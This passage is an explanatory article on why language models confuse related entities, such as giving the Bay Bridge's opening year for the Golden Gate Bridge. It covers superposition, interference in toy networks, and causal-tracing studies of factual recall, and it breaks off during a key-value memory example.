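# How language models confuse closely related concepts: overlapping features, wrong completions and tests of separation

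## Background: features, superposition and the confusion of two landmarks

A large language model predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Such models sometimes finish a sentence about one thing with a fact about a similar thing. In a constructed example, a model receives the words "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in the year" and continues with 1936. The right answer is 1937. The opening celebrations began on May 27 of that year with a Pedestrian Day, according to the Golden Gate Bridge District's *Opening Fiesta Week*. The model's answer is the year that the San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge opened a few miles away, on November 12, according to the regional transport agency, Bay Area Metro (2020).

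One possible explanation for errors of this kind comes from interpretability, the study of the computations inside these models. A model has to hold more concepts than it has room to represent separately, so its internal representations overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap might let a fact about one bridge disturb the answer about the other. There is little direct evidence that superposition causes such mistakes, and there are competing explanations.

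### What counts as entity confusion

Entity confusion occurs when a model gives an answer that is false of the entity asked about but true of a related one. An entity can be a person, place, organisation, building or any other distinct thing with its own attributes. The definition does not specify the cause of the wrong answer. A model that has not learned a bridge's date could guess 1936 because it is a plausible year for a big American bridge, and the guess would meet the definition if 1936 happened to be correct for a related bridge. Researchers studying confusion therefore first have to find out what the model has learned.

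Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, did this by asking a model each question six times, once taking its most likely answer and five times with some randomness. If the right answer never appeared, they counted the model as ignorant; if it appeared every time, they counted the fact as known. They set aside the cases in between. They then asked the known questions again with altered prompts, which ranged from a harmless request for factual answers to a series of planted wrong answers. The three models, all small by current standards, got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong. Mistral-7B, for example, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when the prompt merely asked for precise answers. The Mariana Trench is in the Pacific, so the error fits the definition of entity confusion,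 but the experiment doesn't show that the Mariana Trench contributed to it.

The two kinds of error also respond differently to prompting. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual regardless of any issues in the text, it corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, depending on the model and setting, but at most 3.2% of those made from lack of knowledge.

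Language models make many kinds of errors despite knowing the relevant facts, and many of these errors don't involve a similar entity. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied errors that do, using pairs of scientists with similar biographies. For each pair, they had a model write a description that fitted both scientists, then added one fact that ruled one of them out. The model under test had to name the right scientist. It also answered two separate probe questions, each testing whether it knew one relevant fact in isolation. With little time for reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both probe questions correctly for 76% of the 2,925 items, but it still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of the items where it had done so. When the prompt supplied both biographies, its error rate across all items fell to 0.17%.

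The same group built a smaller set of pairs from athletes, musicians and buildings. Buildings, the domain closest to the two-bridge example, were the hardest. GPT-5.2 chose correctly in 413 of 500 cases, against 464 for athletes and 452 for musicians. A difference in knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap, because both facts were known for 425 of the 500 items in each domain. The task differs importantly from the running example because Hu and colleagues gave the model both candidates, whereas a model completing the sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge has to bring in the Bay Bridge unprompted.

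Entity confusion also differs from invention. The date 1936 is real but attached to the wrong object, whereas a model that credits the bridge to an engineer who never lived has made something up. Researchers call both of these hallucination, along with many other errors. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites a common division of hallucinations into statements that contradict a source and fabrications that nobody can verify. Neither category is specific to true facts attached to the wrong object.

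Ambiguous names cause another kind of confusion. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions they cannot answer, includes the question "What is the bat's weight?" with a text that mentions both a baseball bat and the animal. Refusing is the right response because the question doesn't specify which bat it means. "The Golden Gate Bridge" refers to only one object, whereas "the big bridge in San Francisco" would be ambiguous.

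Systems that fetch documents before they answer can also mix up entities. *MES-RAG* (2025) describes "Confusion Among Similar Entities" as a retrieval problem in which the system fetches similar texts about different things and the model draws on the wrong one. The answer may look just like the 1936 error, but this error comes from the fetched text and can be explained without superposition.

### How a model represents a bridge

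A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of processing steps called layers. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, alternates between attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process each token separately.

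Each layer reads from the list it receives and adds to it, rather than replacing it. The running total for a token is its residual stream. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the stream as the main pathway to follow through the network, from a token's first rough representation to the final prediction. In the running example, the prediction comes from the stream of the last token, "year", so whatever the model has stored about the bridge must reach that position by the final layer to affect the prediction.

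An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that the model holds at one layer for one token. Researchers also use the word for how strongly a single concept is present in that vector.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every possible next token, and then into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose, with made-up numbers and each year counted as one token, that 1937 has a logit of 6.0 and 1936 a logit of 5.2. Between those two years alone, the model gives 1937 a probability of about 69% and 1936 about 31%. If it picks at random according to those probabilities, it will print the wrong year roughly three times in ten, even though the right year always has the higher score. A single wrong completion is therefore weak evidence of what a model has stored, and a fairly small change to the logits can give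 the wrong year the higher score.

The leading view of how activations represent concepts is that each concept corresponds to a direction. A feature is a property or concept that the model represents internally, and on this view each feature has its own direction in the space of possible activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation as a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, in which each W is the direction of a feature and each x is how strongly that feature is present. For example, one can measure how strongly an activation involves the Golden Gate Bridge by how far it extends along the Golden Gate direction. For an entity like the bridge, Beckmann and Queloz interpret this strength as how much the text makes the entity relevant to predicting the next token. There is no settled definition of a feature, and Elhage and colleagues offered three working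 definitions without committing to any.

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

If all features sat at right angles to one another, a model could hold only as many as there are dimensions, or numbers, in its vector. In superposition, a model stores more features than that by using directions that are not all at right angles. This is possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks that had to compress a set of features into fewer dimensions and then recover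 them. Given five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were active most of the time stored only the two most important, at right angles. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was rarely active, the network stored more of them, with some overlap between them.

Superposition causes interference, the false signal that an active feature adds to the reading of another feature whose direction overlaps with its own. If two directions of unit length have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a feature active at full strength adds a tenth of that strength to the reading of the other. Sparsity limits interference, because features that are rarely active seldom disturb one another. The thresholds built into a network's layers can also reduce it by cutting off weak signals before they reach later stages.

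Three tools for looking inside a model come up again and again in this research:

- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The restriction to a few is meant to pull overlapping features apart, so that each entry in the dictionary stands for one recognisable concept.
- A probe, which is a different thing from a probe question, is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to find out what information they carry. Simhi and colleagues used linear ones, which could tell errors of ignorance from errors made despite knowledge, though only to some extent.
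- An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations or weights (the numbers fixed by training), made to see what its output depends on. Strengthening the Golden Gate feature and watching whether the predicted year changes would be one.

### From overlap to a wrong year

Blaming superposition for the wrong opening year assumes that related concepts overlap inside the model and that this overlap causes wrong completions. A separate claim, more useful in practice, is that researchers can test whether a model keeps two related concepts apart. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

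There is good evidence for the general claim that related concepts overlap. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) cites a long line of work in which features align according to their meaning, including early systems that gave each word a single vector and placed similar words close together. This is structural overlap, which occurs because concepts share properties or often appear together. Incidental overlap occurs only because the model has limited space, whatever the concepts mean. The Golden Gate Bridge and the Bay Bridge share a city, a decade and a function, so some structural overlap between them would be unsurprising even in a model with ample space.

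A shortage of dimensions is a less obvious reason for the features of these two bridges to overlap. Beckmann and Queloz note that models can learn to superpose features that rarely occur together, but two bridges in the same city presumably appear in the same texts rather often. A high cosine similarity between their features would therefore not be enough to show that superposition caused the overlap.

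The claim that overlap causes wrong completions is the least established of the three. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) acknowledge that even superposition rests on indirect evidence in large models, chiefly the success of sparse autoencoders. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what their results from toy models imply for real networks. Beckmann and Queloz treat superposition as a useful working hypothesis that may turn out false, and compare it to caloric, the fluid that physicists once thought heat was.

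Even if superposition is real, it explains confusion between concepts only if it produces errors. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing a link. They found that the smaller the angle between two concepts in a model, the more often the model failed to combine them, even where it handled each one separately. But they scored answers only as right or wrong, without checking whether a wrong answer was true of a neighbouring concept. They also measured angles without changing them, so something else could have caused both the small angles and the failures. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did intervene on activations, and found that six models responded less to a push along a mixture of two candidate features than to a push along either one. This would be expected if the network filters out interference, in which case considerable overlap might do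 no harm. Hu and colleagues attribute the confusion between scientists in their study to frequent associations in the training text, an explanation that does not mention directions. They describe their evidence as behavioural and do not claim to have observed the mechanism.

Testing whether a model keeps two entities apart doesn't require settling any of this. One test is to ask about both bridges in many ways and count how often the model gives one bridge's facts for the other. Another is to compare the model's internal representations of the two bridges. These tests can disagree. A model might represent the bridges in distinct directions and still wrongly answer 1936 because that year appeared more often in its training text. Another model might represent them in similar directions but answer correctly every time because its later layers separate them.

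## How overlapping directions produce a false signal

### The toy model

The network in which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition is simple enough to write in two lines:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the strength of each feature, and the matrix W holds one direction per feature. Multiplying W by x adds up those directions in proportion to their strengths, which gives the activation h, a shorter list than x. The second line estimates x from h. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, measures how far the activation extends along each feature's direction. The network then adds a fixed number, the bias b, to each measurement and applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts W and b to bring the result, x′, as close as possible to x.

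If every direction has length 1, the recovered strength of feature i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ)

where cᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the directions of features i and j, and the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the true signal and the sum is the interference.

Elhage and colleagues also studied a version without the ReLU. This version never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions, because interference adds at least as much error as storing the extra features removes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show what the ReLU changes in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory. Their example has two on/off features that share a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down. When only the upward feature is active, the reading for the downward one is −1, and the ReLU turns it into zero. The network makes a mistake only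 when both are active, because they cancel.

Suppose each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the other. Both are then active 1% of the time, and the expected squared error over the two features is 0.02. A network that kept only one feature would have an expected error of 0.1. As the features become rarer, the error from superposition falls with the square of their frequency, while the error from ignoring one feature falls only in proportion to it, so superposition has a larger relative advantage when features are sparse. Without the ReLU, a decoder would explain only half of the variation in each feature, however rare the two were.

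Positive overlap is harder to remove. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to fit five equally important features into two dimensions, with each active 5% of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon. Each direction lies 144° from two of the others, a cosine of −0.81, and the ReLU removes that interference. Its two neighbours are only 72° away, a cosine of +0.31, and a ReLU alone does not remove the interference from them. The trained network also had a slightly negative bias, which pulls small positive readings below zero. This bias weakens true signals too, so the lengths of the directions changed during training to compensate.

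A bias large enough to cancel one neighbour may not cancel two. If both neighbours of a feature are fully active, together they contribute 0.62. When each is active on 5% of inputs, both are active on only about one input in 400, so the resulting mistakes are too rare to have much effect on the network's overall performance.

Some overlaps make different inputs indistinguishable to all later processing. Shi and colleagues describe three features with directions 120° apart in a plane. When only one feature is active, a ReLU recovers it perfectly. When all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, so the activation is the same as when none is active.

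### A worked example with two bridges

The same arithmetic applies to the Golden Gate Bridge and the Bay Bridge. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has one feature for each bridge and one for San Francisco, all with directions of length 1. The Bay Bridge direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the Golden Gate direction and 0.2 with the San Francisco direction. The bias on the Bay Bridge reading is −0.4, so the feature registers only when its reading exceeds 0.4.

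| Active features | Reading for the Bay Bridge | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 0.3 | 0 |
| Golden Gate Bridge, and San Francisco at half strength | 0.4 | 0 |
| Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Bay Bridge | 1.0 | 0.6 |

If only the Golden Gate feature or only the San Francisco feature is active, the threshold removes the false signal completely. When both are fully active, their contributions add up to 0.5 and a false signal of 0.1 gets through, a sixth of what the real Bay Bridge would produce. The rest of the text can also change the result. For example, another active feature with a cosine of −0.2 to the Bay Bridge would cancel San Francisco's contribution.

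The San Francisco feature might also strengthen the correct answer. If its cosine similarity to the Golden Gate direction is also 0.2, it raises the Golden Gate reading from 1.0 to 1.2. With the same bias of −0.4 on both bridges, the final readings would be 0.8 for the Golden Gate Bridge and 0.1 for the Bay Bridge. The overlap still produces a false signal for the Bay Bridge, but the correct signal is eight times as strong.

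Producing a wrong year takes more than a false signal of 0.1. In the earlier example of logits, 1937 led 1936 by 0.8. To close that gap with this signal alone, later layers would have to add 8 to the logit of 1936 for every unit of Bay Bridge strength. Unlike the toy model, real transformers also do not pass each feature through its own threshold, and Shi and colleagues point out that a later layer may use a feature without first recovering its exact strength.

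Elhage and colleagues showed that interference can cause errors in their own networks. They calculated small changes to the input, each limited to a tenth of the average input's size, that would make the overlaps add up. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks, and the vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The changes were chosen to cause as much error as possible, which ordinary text is not written to do.

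### Why chance overlap is a weak explanation

The cosine similarities in the worked example are far larger than chance would produce in a model of realistic size. Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine similarity that averages zero and has a typical size of about 1/√d, according to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). In 4,096 dimensions, the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the full distribution, in which more than 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine similarity within 0.047 of zero, three times the typical size. By the same formula, the probability of a cosine similarity of 0.3 or more is below one in 10⁸⁰.

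A model with very many features will contain some pairs that are closer than usual, but still not very close. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the nearest to any given direction would have a cosine of about 0.08 with it, and the closest of the half a trillion pairs would have a cosine of roughly 0.11. In a simulation in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the smallest angle among 100,000 random pairs in 3,072 dimensions was 85.29°, a cosine of about 0.08. In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013), Cai, Fan and Jiang worked out how these extreme angles behave as the number of vectors grows.

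Chance overlap becomes a bigger problem when many features are active together. Suppose that 100 are active at full strength. Their contributions to an unrelated feature partly cancel, because some are positive and some negative, so the total grows only with the square root of the number of active features. The typical total is √(100/4096), or about 0.16, which is ten times the typical overlap of a single pair and twice the overlap of the nearest direction in a million.

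With noise of this size, about one inactive feature in 200 would exceed a threshold of 0.4. A model with a million randomly arranged features would then falsely detect about 5,000 of them in every text. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would reduce the expected number to less than one, but a true signal of strength 1 would then exceed the threshold by only 0.2. A working model with that many features would therefore need to arrange them better than randomly, or filter noise better than a single threshold can.

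Noise from chance overlap is unrelated to meaning. The 100 active features would be as likely to set off a feature for Norwegian cheese as the one for the Bay Bridge. The Golden Gate feature would contribute only about a hundredth of the variance, so replacing it with another feature would barely change the result. Chance overlap could make a model less accurate in general, but it doesn't explain why the errors fall on similar entities.

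If 1937 and 1936 already have nearly equal logits for some other reason, a small random disturbance could still determine which one the model outputs. The near tie would then explain why 1936 was the rival, and the disturbance would explain only why it won on that occasion.

Training can hardly reduce the total overlap among directions below that of random directions, even by spreading them as widely as possible. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the sum of the squared overlaps among directions of length 1. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound implies a typical overlap of 0.0156, which matches the value for random directions to three significant figures. Training still determines which pairs overlap and whether each overlap is positive or negative, based on how the features occur in the data.

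### Why related concepts lie closer than chance

When two features have positively overlapping directions, the presence of one raises the reading for the other. This helps if the features usually occur together, but it produces only false alarms if they never do. The arrangement of directions with the lowest error therefore depends on which features appear in the same inputs.

In one test, Elhage and colleagues made some features always appear together. When the network had enough room, it placed those features at right angles. With less room, it placed them side by side, and with too little room for both, it merged them into one direction. Features that never appeared together tended to overlap and point in opposite directions, which lets the ReLU remove the interference.

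It isn't clear which of these results applies to the two bridges. The bridges may often appear in the same article, but a given sentence will usually be about only one of them. The toy networks also had only a handful of artificial features each, whereas real concepts have patterns of co-occurrence with thousands of others.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the artificial features with words from real text. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in a large collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out prepositions and other very common words. Each example was a "bag of words", which recorded which of these words occurred in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs but not their order or number. The network had the same design as that of Elhage and colleagues. It compressed the 10,000 yes-or-no values into far fewer dimensions, from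 200 to 1,000 in the main experiments, and then tried to recover them. The researchers trained it on about 1.6 million examples and checked the results on another 180,000. Because every feature was a known word, they could calculate how much each one interfered with the others.

Prieto and colleagues compared how well a network recovered a word on its own and alongside the words it usually appears with. The network recovered "Christmas" better with those words present, whereas it would do best with the word alone if interference were only noise. Given only "Christmas", one network returned a strength of 0.2 when the correct value was 1. In 81% of the examples containing "Christmas" that were used to check the network, the other words brought the strength closer to the correct value, with "December" among the most helpful. They call this effect constructive interference.

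The effect was stronger for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band members. The network recovered almost none of the variation when it received one of these words alone, but more than half when the word appeared in context, so most of what looked like a memory of the word was in effect inferred from the words around it.

A passage may contain many of the words that normally accompany "Beatles" but not "Beatles" itself, so inferring "Beatles" from those words can be wrong. In such cases, the related words still raised the reading for "Beatles", but the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed it. Constructive interference and filtering therefore both affected the same feature in the same network.

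An article about the Golden Gate Bridge contains words that often appear with the Bay Bridge, such as "San Francisco", "bridge", "bay" and "toll". If the filter were too weak, the network would register the Bay Bridge as well. This example extrapolates from the work of Prieto and colleagues, who measured whether a network could recover the words in a passage but did not test it on facts.

The arrangement of the directions reflected the same patterns. With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and proper names. A cluster of scientific words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The network had been given no information about meaning, so the clusters came from co-occurrence alone. They became weaker at 800 dimensions, where the network had more room to separate words.

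They returned at 800 dimensions when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language model training. Storing each feature separately and filtering out the interference requires a direction of about length 1 for every feature, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of features. If related features share directions instead, that sum can fall to the number of dimensions, which in the ideal case means 800 rather than 10,000. Weight decay therefore favours shared directions even when the network has room for more separation.

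Common words separated with fewer dimensions than rare ones. In small networks the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, since neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages, and the first ten Roman numerals also lay in order. As the researchers added dimensions, the months moved to right angles to one another while the rarer numerals still overlapped. If entities in language models behave similarly, a model should separate two famous bridges before two obscure ones.

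Prieto and colleagues found the same clusters and circles with another collection of web text, and in a two-layer transformer that they had trained to list the words seen so far rather than to predict the next one. They describe the bag-of-words setting as intentionally simple, and they cannot yet fully explain when constructive interference or filtering dominates.

### The objection from meaningful similarity

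In the simplest version of the theory, features overlap only because the network has more features than dimensions. Randomly reassigning the directions among the features would then leave the network working equally well, provided the total interference stayed the same. The cosine similarity between two features would be unrelated to their meanings.

This does not fit the evidence that features align by meaning, including those that sparse autoencoders recover. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models use the alignment of related features to encode relations and share information, rather than keeping features as close to right angles as space allows. The same idea appears in older theories of distributed representation. The 2026 evidence comes from a relatively small set of features that the researchers could compare with human ratings.

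Prieto and colleagues offer a way to accept the objection and keep superposition. They argue that the simple theory was wrong to treat features as independent. When features are correlated, compression alone can produce clusters of features with related meanings, so these clusters are not evidence against a shortage of space.

Their own experiments also include a case that compression doesn't explain. They trained a network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so there was no pattern of co-occurrence to learn. The network's representations of the cities were still arranged like a map. A probe trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of the rest with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions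 that encoded the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. Nearby cities had similar representations because the network used location in its calculations.

Two bridges in San Francisco could have similar representations because they share features, even if no feature interferes with any other. Suppose that a model represents each bridge as the sum of four features of equal strength: one for bridges, one for San Francisco, one for the 1930s and one unique to that bridge. Suppose also that all five distinct features are at right angles to one another. The activations for the two bridges share three of their four features, so their cosine similarity is 0.75. High similarity between two activations is therefore poor evidence of superposition, and only the directions of the individual features could show whether it is present.

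The objection is about why directions overlap, and it doesn't change how interference is calculated. If the directions of the two bridge-specific features have a cosine similarity of 0.3, an active Golden Gate feature adds 0.3 to the Bay Bridge reading, whether the directions overlap because the network is short of space, because the features co-occur or because the network uses the overlap.

### Incidental overlap, structural overlap and a missing distinction

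*Spectral Superposition* (2026) applies the distinction between incidental and structural overlap to interference. Its example of structural interference has five features, some from a hand game and the others from a coin. Features interfere within each group but not between the groups. A list of the five directions would omit this grouping, so the paper proposes measuring how features share space as well as finding the features themselves.

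A model can also confuse two entities because it has stored too little that distinguishes them. The merged features that Elhage and colleagues found are an extreme case. When a network had room for only one of two co-occurring features, a and b, it kept the combination (a + b)/√2 and dropped (a − b)/√2. For the bridges, this would mean storing that a text is about one of San Francisco's large bridges but not which one. The activation would then contain nothing to tell the bridges apart, so no threshold could separate them.

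A model can merge two features even when they occur independently. Shi and colleagues report a calculation by Tom McGrath, published as a comment on the work of Elhage and colleagues, for two independent features in one dimension with no bias. If both features are important and often active, the best solution can give each a weight near 1/√2. When only one feature is active, at full strength, the readings for both are then about 0.5. McGrath calls this a "confused feature" regime.

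A weak distinguishing feature is a milder version of the same problem. Prieto and colleagues found that even the words their networks recovered badly, with less than 30% of the variation explained, lay in the right clusters. The networks had learned which words tend to appear together before they could identify the individual words. By analogy, a language model might place the Bay Bridge correctly among the large bridges of California but store little specific to it. In the example with four features, reducing each bridge's own feature to a fifth of its strength raises the cosine similarity of the activations from 0.75 to 0.99, again without any interference.

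These causes lead one to expect different errors and different remedies:

| Cause | What the model stores | Expected errors | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental overlap | Separate features that overlap because space is short | Spread over unrelated entities | More dimensions, or fewer features active at once |
| Structural overlap | Separate features that overlap because the concepts share properties or company | Concentrated on related entities, especially when the text activates what they share | Better filtering, or a prompt that activates fewer of the shared features |
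| Missing or weak distinguishing feature | What the entities share, with little that is specific to either | Concentrated on related entities in most contexts | Learning the distinction, since filtering has little to work with |

These expectations are inferences from toy models. A single answer of 1936 for the Golden Gate Bridge would fit either structural overlap or a weak distinguishing feature. If the model reliably gives the correct date for each bridge when asked about them separately, it must store something that distinguishes them, which rules out a complete merger. The distinguishing feature could still be strong enough for a plain question but too weak for a complicated one.

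### Interference weights

Overlap also affects the connections between features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies these by calculating how strongly each feature influences each output once compression is included. This strength is called a virtual weight, and in the toy model the virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. Ideally each feature would affect only its own output, but overlapping directions also connect it to other outputs. These extra connections are interference weights. In a language model, one might be a connection from the Golden Gate feature to the logit for 1936 that exists only because the Golden Gate direction overlaps with others.

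The researchers' first network has 100 features in 20 dimensions, and each feature is active 2% of the time. Only 100 of its 10,000 virtual weights connect a feature to its own output. The researchers stopped training early because the result then looked more like that of an earlier study of a real one-layer language model.

They propose two definitions of an interference weight:

- One compares the observed weight with an ideal one, roughly the weight that the network would have if it did not need to compress. The difference between the two is interference.
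- The other uses the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The researchers remove one weight and see how the loss changes. If the loss rises, the weight was doing useful work. If it stays the same or falls, the weight is interference.

Interference can be defined by comparing a weight with its ideal value or by measuring the weight's effect on the loss, and the two definitions can disagree. Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and compression has reduced it to 0.8. The first definition counts the difference of −0.2 as interference, while the second counts the whole weight as useful because removing it would increase the loss.

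Olah and colleagues then trained a second network from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. A similar comparison could help check for entity confusion. If several independently trained models all connected the Golden Gate Bridge with 1936, the link would probably not be an accident of compression.

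Correlated features complicate that check. Another experiment used two groups of 100 features, and features from different groups were never active together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were strongly negative. Interference in this network partly followed the structure of the data, so some of it could recur from one model to the next.

Size alone doesn't identify interference weights either. Olah and colleagues built a more complicated toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size. Testing every weight by removing it is impractical in a large model because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features would give 100 trillion virtual weights. The researchers therefore turned to indicators that take less compute, such as a weight's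 average effect and how often it has an effect, and compared them with the change in loss from removing the weight in the toy network.

A follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, examines a small transformer and notes that large virtual weights can connect components that never interact on the data, which gives the misleading impression that the connection has a function. According to a summary in the same series, the follow-up uses two measures. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight affects the function that the model computes, and helpfulness measures how removing the weight changes the loss. A large weight between the Golden Gate Bridge and 1936 would therefore justify further investigation but would not yet explain the wrong answer.

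Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat their 2025 results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes briefly at a lab meeting, and they attach "low confidence" to all their claims. They suspect, but are not fully convinced, that researchers who study a model's alignment may be able to ignore interference weights. Someone studying wrong opening years could not ignore them, because superposition might produce the error in several ways, including through a connection that training never favoured.

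## Where in the network one entity is taken for another

To complete the bridge prompt correctly, a model has to combine several tokens into one name, retrieve what it has stored about that bridge, and move the right fact to the last token, "year". It could confuse the bridge with the Bay Bridge at any of these steps.

### From the name to the last token

Much later work on these steps builds on two studies. The earlier one, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), used a method called causal tracing. It ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. The first run was normal. The second added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. The third kept the noise but restored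 a single activation to its value from the first run. If the probability of the right answer recovered, the answer depended on information in that activation.

Restoring one activation at the last token of the name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points on average. Most of this effect came from the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Restoring their outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs receive a representation of the entity and add stored facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

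This makes the last token of the name important, and for the two bridges it is probably the same token, "Bridge". Both names then start from the same vector at that position, so the model can only distinguish them there by using attention to bring in information from "Golden Gate" or "Bay". A follow-up study, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), found that attention at this position had a strong effect in the earliest layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, probably because the model was recognising the tokens as one name. Attention there did not seem important for recalling facts. If too little information from "Golden Gate" reached the last token, the MLPs would have to retrieve facts for some large bridge without a clear indication of which one.

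*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced the later steps in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts per model. The researchers stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens across a few neighbouring layers. Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. In the running example, the last token would first receive the information that the answer should be an opening year, and then information about the bridge.

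By that point, the name's last token holds much more than the requested fact. Geva and colleagues used its activation to rank the vocabulary with the logit lens, which treats an intermediate activation as if it were the model's final one. Close to half of the top 50 tokens were distinctive words from Wikipedia passages about the entity. Switching off ten consecutive MLPs in the early layers of GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

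One of their examples looks a little like a mix-up. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the high-ranking tokens in GPT-2 included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The logit lens gives only an approximate reading, and a passage about Sukarno could mention Thailand for good reasons. Still, the representation of a name can evidently contain attributes that fit a related entity better, and later layers have to keep those attributes out of the prediction.

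Attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, select most of the answers. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, the output of at least one attention layer at the last token ranked the model's eventual answer first, compared with 31.3% for at least one MLP. When attention extracted the answer, it had ranked only about 1,000th on average at the name's last token, so the heads did not simply copy the top-ranked attribute.

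The heads may also hold some facts themselves. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, the weights of some head already linked a token of the name to the answer. Relying on a single token could lead a model to confuse the two bridges, because a head that relied on "Bridge" would treat them alike.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar sequence in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Early heads gathered the name into its last token, and later heads moved attributes from there to the end of the prompt. The general order of the steps therefore holds in more than one family of models. It is less certain where the facts are stored. Geva and colleagues emphasised earlier MLPs than Meng and colleagues did, and attributed a larger role to attention heads. Their analysis also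 covered only prompts that the models completed correctly, so it doesn't show what happens when recall goes wrong.

### Facts stored as keys and values

Meng and colleagues treat the second half of an MLP as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. The first half turns the activation into a vector called a key, which identifies the entity. The second half multiplies the key by a matrix W to get a second vector, called a value, which contains facts about the entity. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.

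The simplest way to store several pairs in one matrix is to add them up:

W = Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ

Each term vⱼkⱼᵀ returns the value vⱼ in proportion to how far the input extends along the key kⱼ. If all keys have length 1, reading the memory with the first key gives

Wk₁ = Σ vⱼ(kⱼ·k₁) = v₁ + Σ (kⱼ·k₁)vⱼ

where the last sum runs over every key except the first. The product kⱼ·k₁ is the cosine similarity between two keys. Perpendicular keys contribute nothing, so the memory returns v₁ exactly. Any other key adds part of its own value.

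Suppose the keys for the two bridges have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Reading with the Golden Gate key then returns the Golden Gate value plus 60% of the Bay Bridge value. This is useful for attributes the bridges share. If both values contain "San Francisco" at strength 1, it comes back at 1.6. For the opening year, the same overlap mixes in the Bay Bridge's 1936.

The outcome depends on how strongly the memory stores each year. Suppose the Golden Gate value raises the logit of 1937 by 5 and nothing else affects the logit of either year. The number is again made up, and each year is treated as one token.

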